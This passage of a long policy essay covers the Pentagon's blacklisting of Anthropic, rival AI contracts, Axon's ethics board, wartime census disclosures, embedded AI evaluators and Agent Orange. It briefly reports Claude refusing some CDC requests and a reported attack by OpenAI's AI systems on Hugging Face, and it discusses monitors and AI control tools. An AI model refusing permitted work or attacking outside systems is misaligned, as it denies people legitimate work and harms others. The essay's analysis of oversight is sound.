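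Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition would make any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable a certain threat. The words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", support her reading. The majority's best textual point is that the 2018 law covers "any person", while the older law requires an adversary.

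The courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority, which observed that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without penalty. The Pentagon acted only after the company turned down the contract term. Lin stressed that Anthropic had been defending its bans in private for months, and that Hegseth threatened it only after the dispute reached the press.

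The dates cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memo suggests that both mattered, since it says the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

### Could safety limits make an operation fail?

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority's reasoning in the D.C. Circuit opinion has four steps.

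1. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain principles and to refuse some tasks.
2. These limits have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. A dispute arose over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation that was already under way.
4. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would perform as needed.

It is reasonable to worry that soldiers who plan around an AI system could be in danger if it refuses a request halfway through an operation, when a commander may have no time to find a substitute. But the argument treats limits that Anthropic trained into the model and limits that existed only in the contract as the same. The two disputed bans were only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so they could not have made Claude shut down. Deleting them would also not have changed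 how the model was trained.

Lin's order contains little evidence of past refusals. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The overseas incident began when an Anthropic executive commented on the operation to a software supplier. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

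Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a wider role in operations. A commander could still object that, in an emergency, the decision would rest with a company's staff.

Testing could reduce the uncertainty. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each Claude model before approving it, and Michael's memo did not explain why this was not enough. Government lawyers said in court that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That is a fair point, but it applies to every company's models. At the May hearing, two of the three appeals judges suggested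 that unpredictability combined with distrust of the supplier might be reason enough (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

This reasoning could affect builders of AI control tools. A program that holds an AI agent's action until a person approves it is, in the majority's words, declining "to grant or allow" something. The Pentagon would still have to show a risk to national security, which would be harder if its own officers set the rules and easier if the builder could switch the tool off. The hypothetical contract for a log monitor included a licence key that expires after 90 days, which would give the builder much the same power that Michael's memo wrongly attributed to Anthropic. Such a feature helps a builder enforce a contract against an ordinary customer, but it may count against the builder when the customer is an army.

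### The request for a rehearing

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law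 supported the opposite reading.

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to compete for other federal agencies' business, and defence contractors can use Claude for work unrelated to the military. ABC News reported in August that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

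### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The Pentagon's supporters say that people who answer to voters should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, whose judgement may be wrong or commercially motivated. And if five suppliers each had their own list of banned uses, officers would have to work out which list applied before acting.

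The majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei did not dispute that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but he claimed a right not to supply Claude for two purposes.

His reasons for the two bans should be judged separately. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. A manufacturer that knows its product will fail under certain conditions has good reason not to sell it for use in those conditions, and officials should want to hear about the problem. But this objection weakens as the models improve. His objection to mass surveillance was partly moral, and it would get stronger with better models because they could sift more data about more people. An AI company also has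 less claim to special expertise on surveillance.

Relying on the law to limit how a tool is used also gives less protection than it may seem to. Government lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and secret programmes seldom reach a court. In 2002 the Justice Department approved interrogation methods that a later president banned. If a builder had supplied a tool for those interrogations under an all-lawful-uses term, the government could have cited its own lawyers' opinion as proof that it was complying with the contract.

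In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. Those were the two uses Anthropic had banned, so if his statement was true, accepting the bans would have changed little in practice. But the two sides could still have disagreed about what the bans covered. For example, American agencies have bought phone users' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An official might consider it lawful to have an AI model analyse millions of such records, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance.

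The principles conflict less than the public argument suggested. Under Lin's ruling, a government can still refuse to buy a restricted product, and a company can still refuse to sell an unrestricted one. The principles do conflict when the government already depends on the product, because a supplier that leaves suddenly could endanger people. Amodei partly addressed that concern by offering to help with a transition. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out, but it chose a rarely used security law instead.

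### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. It published extracts from the contract soon afterwards, and an amended clause on surveillance a few days later. The court record is the main source for Anthropic's bans. The table compares the terms each company described.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
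|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad national security use, apart from the banned uses | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, compliance with named laws and no unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information; after the amendment, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
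| Other serious decisions | No separate ban in the dispute | The model may not take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a person |
| Technical control | Anthropic could not see or stop the Pentagon's use | OpenAI said it would supply the model only through the cloud and keep control of its own safety measures |

OpenAI's weapons clause bans less than Anthropic's. It applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban them outright. OpenAI said its contract referred to the rules as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The Pentagon might dispute that interpretation, and outsiders cannot check it without the full contract.

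The amended surveillance clause is more substantial because it mentions purchased data, which existing law may not restrict. But its ban on "intentional" surveillance may not cover information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. The clause also describes the limit as consistent with existing law, which the Pentagon could use to argue that the clause adds nothing to that law.

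Hosted access may give OpenAI more control than these clauses do. In an internal memo quoted in Lin's order, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was a competitor who had just lost the business. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon let OpenAI keep more technical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. That would make it harder to believe that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic mainly because it feared a supplier could switch off a model.

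Less is public about the other companies. In February the press reported that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted all lawful uses for classified work. In April *The Information* reported that Google, which had dropped its own list of forbidden applications the year before, had agreed to any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. If so, these limits are a statement of shared intention, and the Pentagon decides whether it is keeping to them.

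### Refusing a sale and controlling a use

Anthropic showed that a company can refuse the American government's terms, but that refusing can be expensive. It estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government later cited news reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing. A small research group might not have the money or the lawyers to last that long. Some of its other customers would also be defence contractors who were afraid to keep working with it.

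A company that refuses a sale cannot control what the buyer does with other products. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic could keep its future models out of autonomous weapons by not supplying those models to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could still build the same weapons with a rival's model if the law and the rival's contract allowed it.

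Anthropic had little control even while the Pentagon was its customer. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored users' requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Nobody has publicly shown that the Pentagon broke either ban, but this is weak evidence that the bans worked, because Anthropic had no way of checking. At best, they held until the Pentagon demanded their removal and then replaced Anthropic.

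Anthropic kept some bargaining power because the government was interested in its next model. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Most safety tools will not attract this kind of interest.

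Even the right to refuse a sale may have limits. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so no court has decided whether the government could use it to make an AI company supply a model without its usual restrictions.

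## Boards, evaluators and laws that watch the sponsor

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not tell whether the Pentagon kept to the two bans. Outsiders sometimes have access that the builder lacks. Some companies have appointed ethics boards or let evaluators work in their offices, and legislatures have passed laws that limit what officials may do with sensitive data. These arrangements differ in how much the outsider can see and what happens when the sponsor no longer wants to be watched.

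### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and sells body cameras to police forces, created a board of outside experts in 2018 to advise it on AI products. According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join, some partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. The agreements let members speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but not about one it was still developing or had dropped.

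Axon promised to consult the board at the earliest stage of a new product, and its engineers answered detailed questions. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and offered another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. But the board could only advise on products, not approve or block them. It reviewed products rather than police forces, so it knew more about Axon's plans than about how officers used the equipment.

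At early meetings, Axon said that it could not look for misuse or tell customers how to use its products. The board pointed out that the company already controlled some aspects of their use. It urged Axon to build products that police could not easily use in troubling ways and that made audits easy. It also refused to endorse any face recognition system that users could fully customise.

In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and that it performed unequally across races and genders. It asked Axon not to develop any face-matching products, whether for cameras or for its online evidence store. According to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, Axon agreed. But its chief executive, Rick Smith, promised less in a public statement quoted by Complex, saying that Axon would not be "commercializing"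 face matching on its body cameras "at this time". That left the company free to research the technology, use it in other products and reverse its decision later.

The board lost its influence in 2022. That spring it voted 8–4 against even a small trial of a Taser-armed drone, as AI News reported. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan for Axon to station Taser drones at possible targets of mass shootings and surround those places with cameras. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, "as our operating principles required".

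Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined because they believed they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. Axon halted its plan for a Taser drone, but Smith maintained that the drone could save lives and that the public ought to discuss it, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

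The resignations and the publicity around them apparently achieved what the vote had not. But the members could resign only once, and Axon then chose a new group of advisers. In 2023 it bought a company that makes drones for the military.

Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras against a watch list of about 7,000 people. The Associated Press reported that around 50 officers took part and that Smith described the trial as early research, not a product launch. If so, Axon had kept to the wording of Smith's 2019 statement, but it was developing the technology the board had asked it to leave alone. The safeguard had lasted about six years. It is hard to know how much of that delay was due to the board, because Smith had also given technical reasons for waiting, and the cameras of 2019 may not have been good enough to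 sell.

Axon's board at least worked in public, whereas nobody has named the members of the board Google promised DeepMind. The Axon board's main weakness was that the company's promises to it had no legal force, so when Smith ignored the duty to consult it, its members could appeal only to the press.

### Census records in wartime

A law still binds a sponsor that has lost interest in the arrangement, unless the legislature changes the law. The US census is a useful test because Congress once changed its confidentiality law during a war.

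Americans have to give the Census Bureau their names, addresses, ages and race. A 1929 law allowed the bureau to use this information only for statistics. The bureau could not publish anything that identified a person, and only its sworn staff could read individual census forms. Congress had reason to be strict, since the bureau had given local draft boards information about individual young men during the First World War.

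After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau quickly tabulated where people of Japanese ancestry lived. In early 1942 it sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help the army on the West Coast, and it supplied counts for individual city blocks. The army used these counts to plan the forced removal of Japanese Americans. The government eventually held about 120,000 of them in camps. The bureau did not clearly break the 1929 law against identifying individuals, because the tables contained no names. Such a ban gives a minority little protection when the sponsor wants to round up all its members and needs to know only which streets to search.

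Congress then removed the ban on disclosing names. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942, passed less than four months after Pearl Harbor, let the Commerce Secretary give any census information to any government agency for use in the war. The bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had already told advisers in January that he would help the military check on individuals if it found people missing.

For decades, the US Census Bureau maintained that it had never handed over names. In 2000 its director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for the part its tables had played in the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, but he still believed it had protected individual records. In 2007 the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson published documents showing that it had released some. In August 1943 the Treasury Department, which ran the Secret Service, asked for a list of people of Japanese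 ancestry in the Washington area, and about a week later the bureau supplied the names and addresses of 79 people. Seltzer and Anderson did not find proof that it had also supplied names for the removals on the West Coast.

The 1943 disclosure was legal, so the 79 people could not have got help from the courts even if they had known about it. Congress had suspended the protection in a published statute, but the bureau's disclosures under that statute stayed secret for more than sixty years. An emergency exception would be harder to abuse if officials had to report each disclosure to a court or an independent inspector.

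The Second War Powers Act had one good safeguard, an expiry date. Congress extended the act several times, but the census provision lapsed in 1947 and the old ban applied again. According to its own history, the Census Bureau refused a request that year from the attorney general, who wanted information on certain individuals for the Federal Bureau of Investigation amid fears of communist influence. The refusal is better evidence that the restored law worked than a period without requests would be, because a powerful department wanted the data.

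The rules are now in Title 13 of the US Code. An employee who discloses a person's answers faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Congress strengthened the rules in 1962, after the Supreme Court ruled that investigators could demand the copies of census forms that companies kept. In 1982 the court refused to let local governments see the bureau's address lists, and in 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act, the main counterterrorism law passed after the September 2001 attacks, did not override census confidentiality.

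The law still does little to restrict the use of tables of population counts. In 2002 and 2003, the US Census Bureau gave officials counts of Arab Americans by city and postcode. The figures were already public, but the bureau tightened its rules on such requests after a privacy group revealed the disclosures. For the 2020 census, it added small random errors to local counts, which makes it harder to work out one household's answers but would not hide a neighbourhood where thousands of people share an ancestry.

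The law protecting the confidentiality of census data failed in the emergency when it mattered most. As far as anyone knows, it has held since 1947, but Congress could suspend it again. The census case supports the argument for designs such as DP-3T, the contact-tracing system that never gave the government a list of people's contacts, because the government cannot use a new law to obtain information that nobody has collected.

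### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began a different experiment with *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who have access to a company similar to that of its staff. In September Amodei promised such access at Anthropic. Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

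Previously, outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the developer's monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

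Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work inside the company. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its four assessors. The table compares the three best-documented arrangements. Its sources are EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

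| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| What they can see | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
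| Who controls publication | METR; Anthropic cannot veto its findings | Transluce, but it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Apollo, but OpenAI must confirm anything learned from staff unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

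In all three cases, the evaluators can reveal whether redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, differ in purpose. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Goodfire's agreement looks a lot like contract work.

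In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said that OpenAI had offered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

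OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce has written that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI's first four assessors all publish such lists, readers will at least know how limited their access was.

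Access also depends on money and goodwill. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator who depends on the company's fee has a reason to avoid offending it, and even one who refuses the fee may want to be invited back.

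In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

Gyges is right about authority, because Amodei's promise of ongoing access is voluntary. OpenAI has less to revoke because its pilots end on their own, and the details of Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, are not final. Ending either programme early would attract attention, as the resignations at Axon did, but a company may be able to avoid a scandal by renewing the agreement on slightly worse terms.

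### METR's first report and what Anthropic removed

The first important test came on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounted for most of the increase.

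METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to reveal this and publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that might help other AI developers move faster.

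The redactions matter more because much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A reader who trusts METR learns what six well-informed people concluded, but cannot check whether they chose the right interpretation. Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied that it would not give the committee the full report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

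Anthropic was less restrictive under an older agreement, even though that agreement gave it more power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, reviewed an internal document from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but redacted nothing. But those reviewers had seen only the company's own risk report. The new team saw much more, so it had more to say that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A builder negotiating for an outside inspector should expect the same trade-off between access and disclosure, and settle in advance who will read the parts that the public can't.

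Under its agreement, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety independently of OpenAI's managers. The committee can then judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result, though it still belongs to the organisation being assessed. A regulator or parliamentary committee that had promised secrecy would be more independent.

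### Seeing a model's behaviour and seeing a tool's use

Most of this work concerns what AI models do. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training encourages models to work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if they did. But an evaluator who studies monitoring records may also learn about the safety tools themselves, such as that a monitor misses certain actions or that a team has turned it off. METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to assess them again.

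A company could redirect the monitor that watches its AI agents to look for employees who talk to journalists, and the monitor would still pass every test of how well it catches a misbehaving agent. OpenAI and its assessors have not announced any plan to check for this kind of misuse. METR's team at Anthropic has wider access and might notice it, but six people studying catastrophic risks may have little time to ask who receives alerts about staff.

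OpenAI's rule about conversations could also keep Apollo from publishing what employees tell it. If an employee told Apollo that managers were using a safety monitor to read personal messages, Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo could establish it another way. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was. The employee would also be taking a risk by speaking, so legal protection for whistleblowers matters to evaluators too.

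Evaluators could help by making a fairly small addition to their task: asking which logs feed each monitor, what it flags and who receives its alerts, then comparing the answers with those from their previous visit. This information reveals no trade secrets about how the company trains its models, so the company would have little excuse to redact it. The tamper-evident settings record proposed earlier for a log monitor would make the comparison quick.

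Nobody inside an AI company can see how a customer uses a copy of its model on a closed network, so METR could not have checked the Pentagon's use of Claude from Anthropic's offices. Monitoring that use would require an evaluator inside the Pentagon, such as its inspector general, or an instruction from Congress.

### The safety institutes' new missions

Governments have also set up evaluators, which depend on a sponsor too. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023. The United States then created an institute of the same name within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement standards. Both tested advanced models, mostly through voluntary agreements with the companies that made them.

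In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre would test for threats to national security, look for hidden dangers in foreign AI systems and resist what the government saw as burdensome regulation abroad.

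| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Kept | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks; research on controlling AI systems | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks; voluntary agreements with companies |
| Dropped or reduced | Work on bias | Safety as the stated purpose |
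| Added | A team on criminal misuse, with the interior ministry | Assessments of foreign models; defending American companies against foreign rules |

The change in Britain was smaller than the new name suggested. The institute continued to study how to keep AI systems under human control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Scientists who had joined to work on dangerous capabilities could carry on much as before, but the institute no longer sponsored research on discrimination.

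The American changes went further. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the standards agency had removed references to AI safety and fairness from its instructions to partner researchers, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". That September the renamed centre published an evaluation that found the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones and were easier to hijack. The government now also had a commercial reason to publish poor results for a Chinese model, though the tests may well have been sound and users need to know about such weaknesses. Researchers who had designed tests to find dangers in any company's models might not have wanted them used in a trade contest.

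Both changes were legal and public, and neither required a vote. No statute fixed either institute's purpose, so a minister could change it with an announcement. By contrast, the Census Bureau could lawfully give names to the Treasury in 1943 only because Congress had passed an act allowing it. A builder who hands a test to a government evaluator should check whether the evaluator's purpose is set by law or only by a minister's announcement.

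### Resident evaluators with legal powers

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks, but METR lacks their legal powers and protections. American law lets examiners of national banks inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Regulators can fine a bank or order it to change its practices, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiners. Banks pay for the examinations through compulsory fees, which is close to the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer.

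Legal powers help only if officials use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time. Bank examiners also normally keep their findings secret, so the public may learn less from them than from METR's redacted report.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a review by the newsletter Transformer. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and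 Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up evaluations without stationing staff at the companies. Anthropic has promised that by 15 December it will offer its own proposal for how governments could support embedded evaluators.

A resident government evaluator would solve the problem of companies withdrawing access, but the evaluator's employer would also be one of the company's customers. If the Pentagon used a safety monitor on American citizens or its own staff, a Commerce Department official inside the company that built it would have to report on a more powerful part of the same government. The Commerce Department, which renamed the American safety institute, would also set the evaluators' priorities unless Congress wrote them into the act. Evaluators would have a better chance of exposing government misuse if the law made them report to Congress as well and protected them from dismissal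 for their findings.

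## What builders can do once a tool is being misused

A builder who finds that a sponsor has redirected a tool can respond in six main ways. The table lists them roughly by how much the builder stands to lose, from least to most, although the order varies between people. For instance, someone with another job lined up loses little by resigning.

| Response | What it requires | What it has achieved |
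|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Records of how the sponsor uses the tool, or a source who has seen them | Aerial photographs helped end crop spraying in Vietnam |
| Object inside | Many colleagues willing to sign, and managers who need them | Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after protests in 2018; a similar letter in 2026 had changed nothing by early May |
| Publish evidence | Findings that outsiders can check, and freedom to release them | Press reports led Microsoft to cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit |
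| Withdraw service | A tool that the builder hosts or must keep supplying | The Israeli unit lost some Microsoft services but had reportedly already moved its data |
| Resign | Savings or another job | Kistiakowsky's quiet exit did not change the Vietnam barrier; nine public resignations helped halt Axon's Taser drone |
| Report to authorities | A law that covers the conduct and protects the person reporting it | No well-known success by AI staff so far |

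Builders first need to establish the facts, because every other response depends on them. Someone who suspects that managers have started using an AI monitor to watch staff could find out which logs feed it, who receives the alerts and who approved the change. They should use only the access their job gives them, because copying confidential files gives the employer a reason to dismiss them that is unrelated to the complaint.

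### Arthur Galston and Agent Orange

In the early 1940s Arthur Galston, a botany graduate student, was studying TIBA, a compound that made soybeans flower sooner, and noticed that high doses made the leaves fall off. Researchers at Camp Detrick, the US Army's biological warfare centre, took up the finding without his knowledge, and in 1946 two of them told him that his thesis had been a model for their work on defoliants. Chou writes in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)* that the thesis led others to develop Agent Orange, the main herbicide of the Vietnam War. Bridger describes a looser connection, in which the army dropped TIBA and chose two other chemicals that worked similarly, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, which it later mixed to make Agent Orange.

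According to *From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon* (Meselson, 2017), American and South Vietnamese aircraft sprayed about 73 million litres of herbicide, nearly two-thirds of it Agent Orange, to strip forests and destroy crops. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was one of the leading campaigners against the spraying.

In December 1965, newspaper reports of the spraying shocked Galston. He had no contract to cancel and no government post to resign, so he began by objecting. The executive committee of the American Society of Plant Physiologists declined to present his resolution to the society's members. He and about a dozen other scientists then wrote to President Johnson about the unknown ecological effects and the danger of depriving Vietnamese children of food. A State Department official replied that the chemicals were harmless.

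By 1967 Meselson and a colleague had collected 5,000 scientists' signatures against chemical weapons in Vietnam. But scientists were divided, and that year the American Society for Microbiology voted 600 to 34 to keep advising the army's biological warfare laboratory.

Under pressure from another scientific association, the Pentagon paid for a review of more than 1,500 studies. In 1967 a senior Pentagon official told the association that nobody had definite answers about long-term damage, but that qualified scientists did not expect serious harm. The review did not clearly confirm that expectation. It contained little about the actual spraying in Vietnam and treated the risks as negligible or unknown. In 1968 most of the association's board called for a field study in Vietnam.

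### Why evidence of birth defects changed the policy

The US National Cancer Institute commissioned a laboratory, Bionetics, to test common pesticides and industrial chemicals. Bionetics found that 2,4,5-T killed or deformed many of the young of mice and rats that received it during pregnancy.

On 29 October 1969, Meselson and two colleagues took the report to President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge. With Meselson still in the room, DuBridge telephoned the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, and the two officials agreed to restrict the chemical. Later that day, the White House announced that the military would use it only away from populated areas and that the government would end its use on American food crops.

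The manufacturer Dow then told DuBridge that the likely cause was dioxin, a poisonous impurity. When further tests found that purer 2,4,5-T still caused birth defects in mice, the government suspended many uses of the chemical in the United States. Packard cancelled the use of Agent Orange in Vietnam the same day, 15 April 1970.

Officials could not easily dismiss the Bionetics study as antiwar propaganda, because a government agency had paid for it as part of a general study of chemicals. It was also a controlled experiment that other laboratories could repeat, while ecologists in Vietnam had to work in a war zone and study forests that bombs and fires had damaged too.

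The study also undermined the government's usual defence that Americans used the same weedkillers at home. Once officials had restricted 2,4,5-T to protect Americans, they would have struggled to justify spraying it on Vietnamese villages. They could also give up one chemical without admitting that the spraying programme, or the war, was wrong. Accepting Galston's moral and ecological objections would have meant conceding much more.

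The military's use of other herbicides supports this explanation. It kept destroying crops with Agent Blue, which contained arsenic but no 2,4,5-T, even though officials had known for two years that civilians were going hungry as a result. An official review in 1968 had estimated that civilians grew 90% of the crops destroyed the year before.

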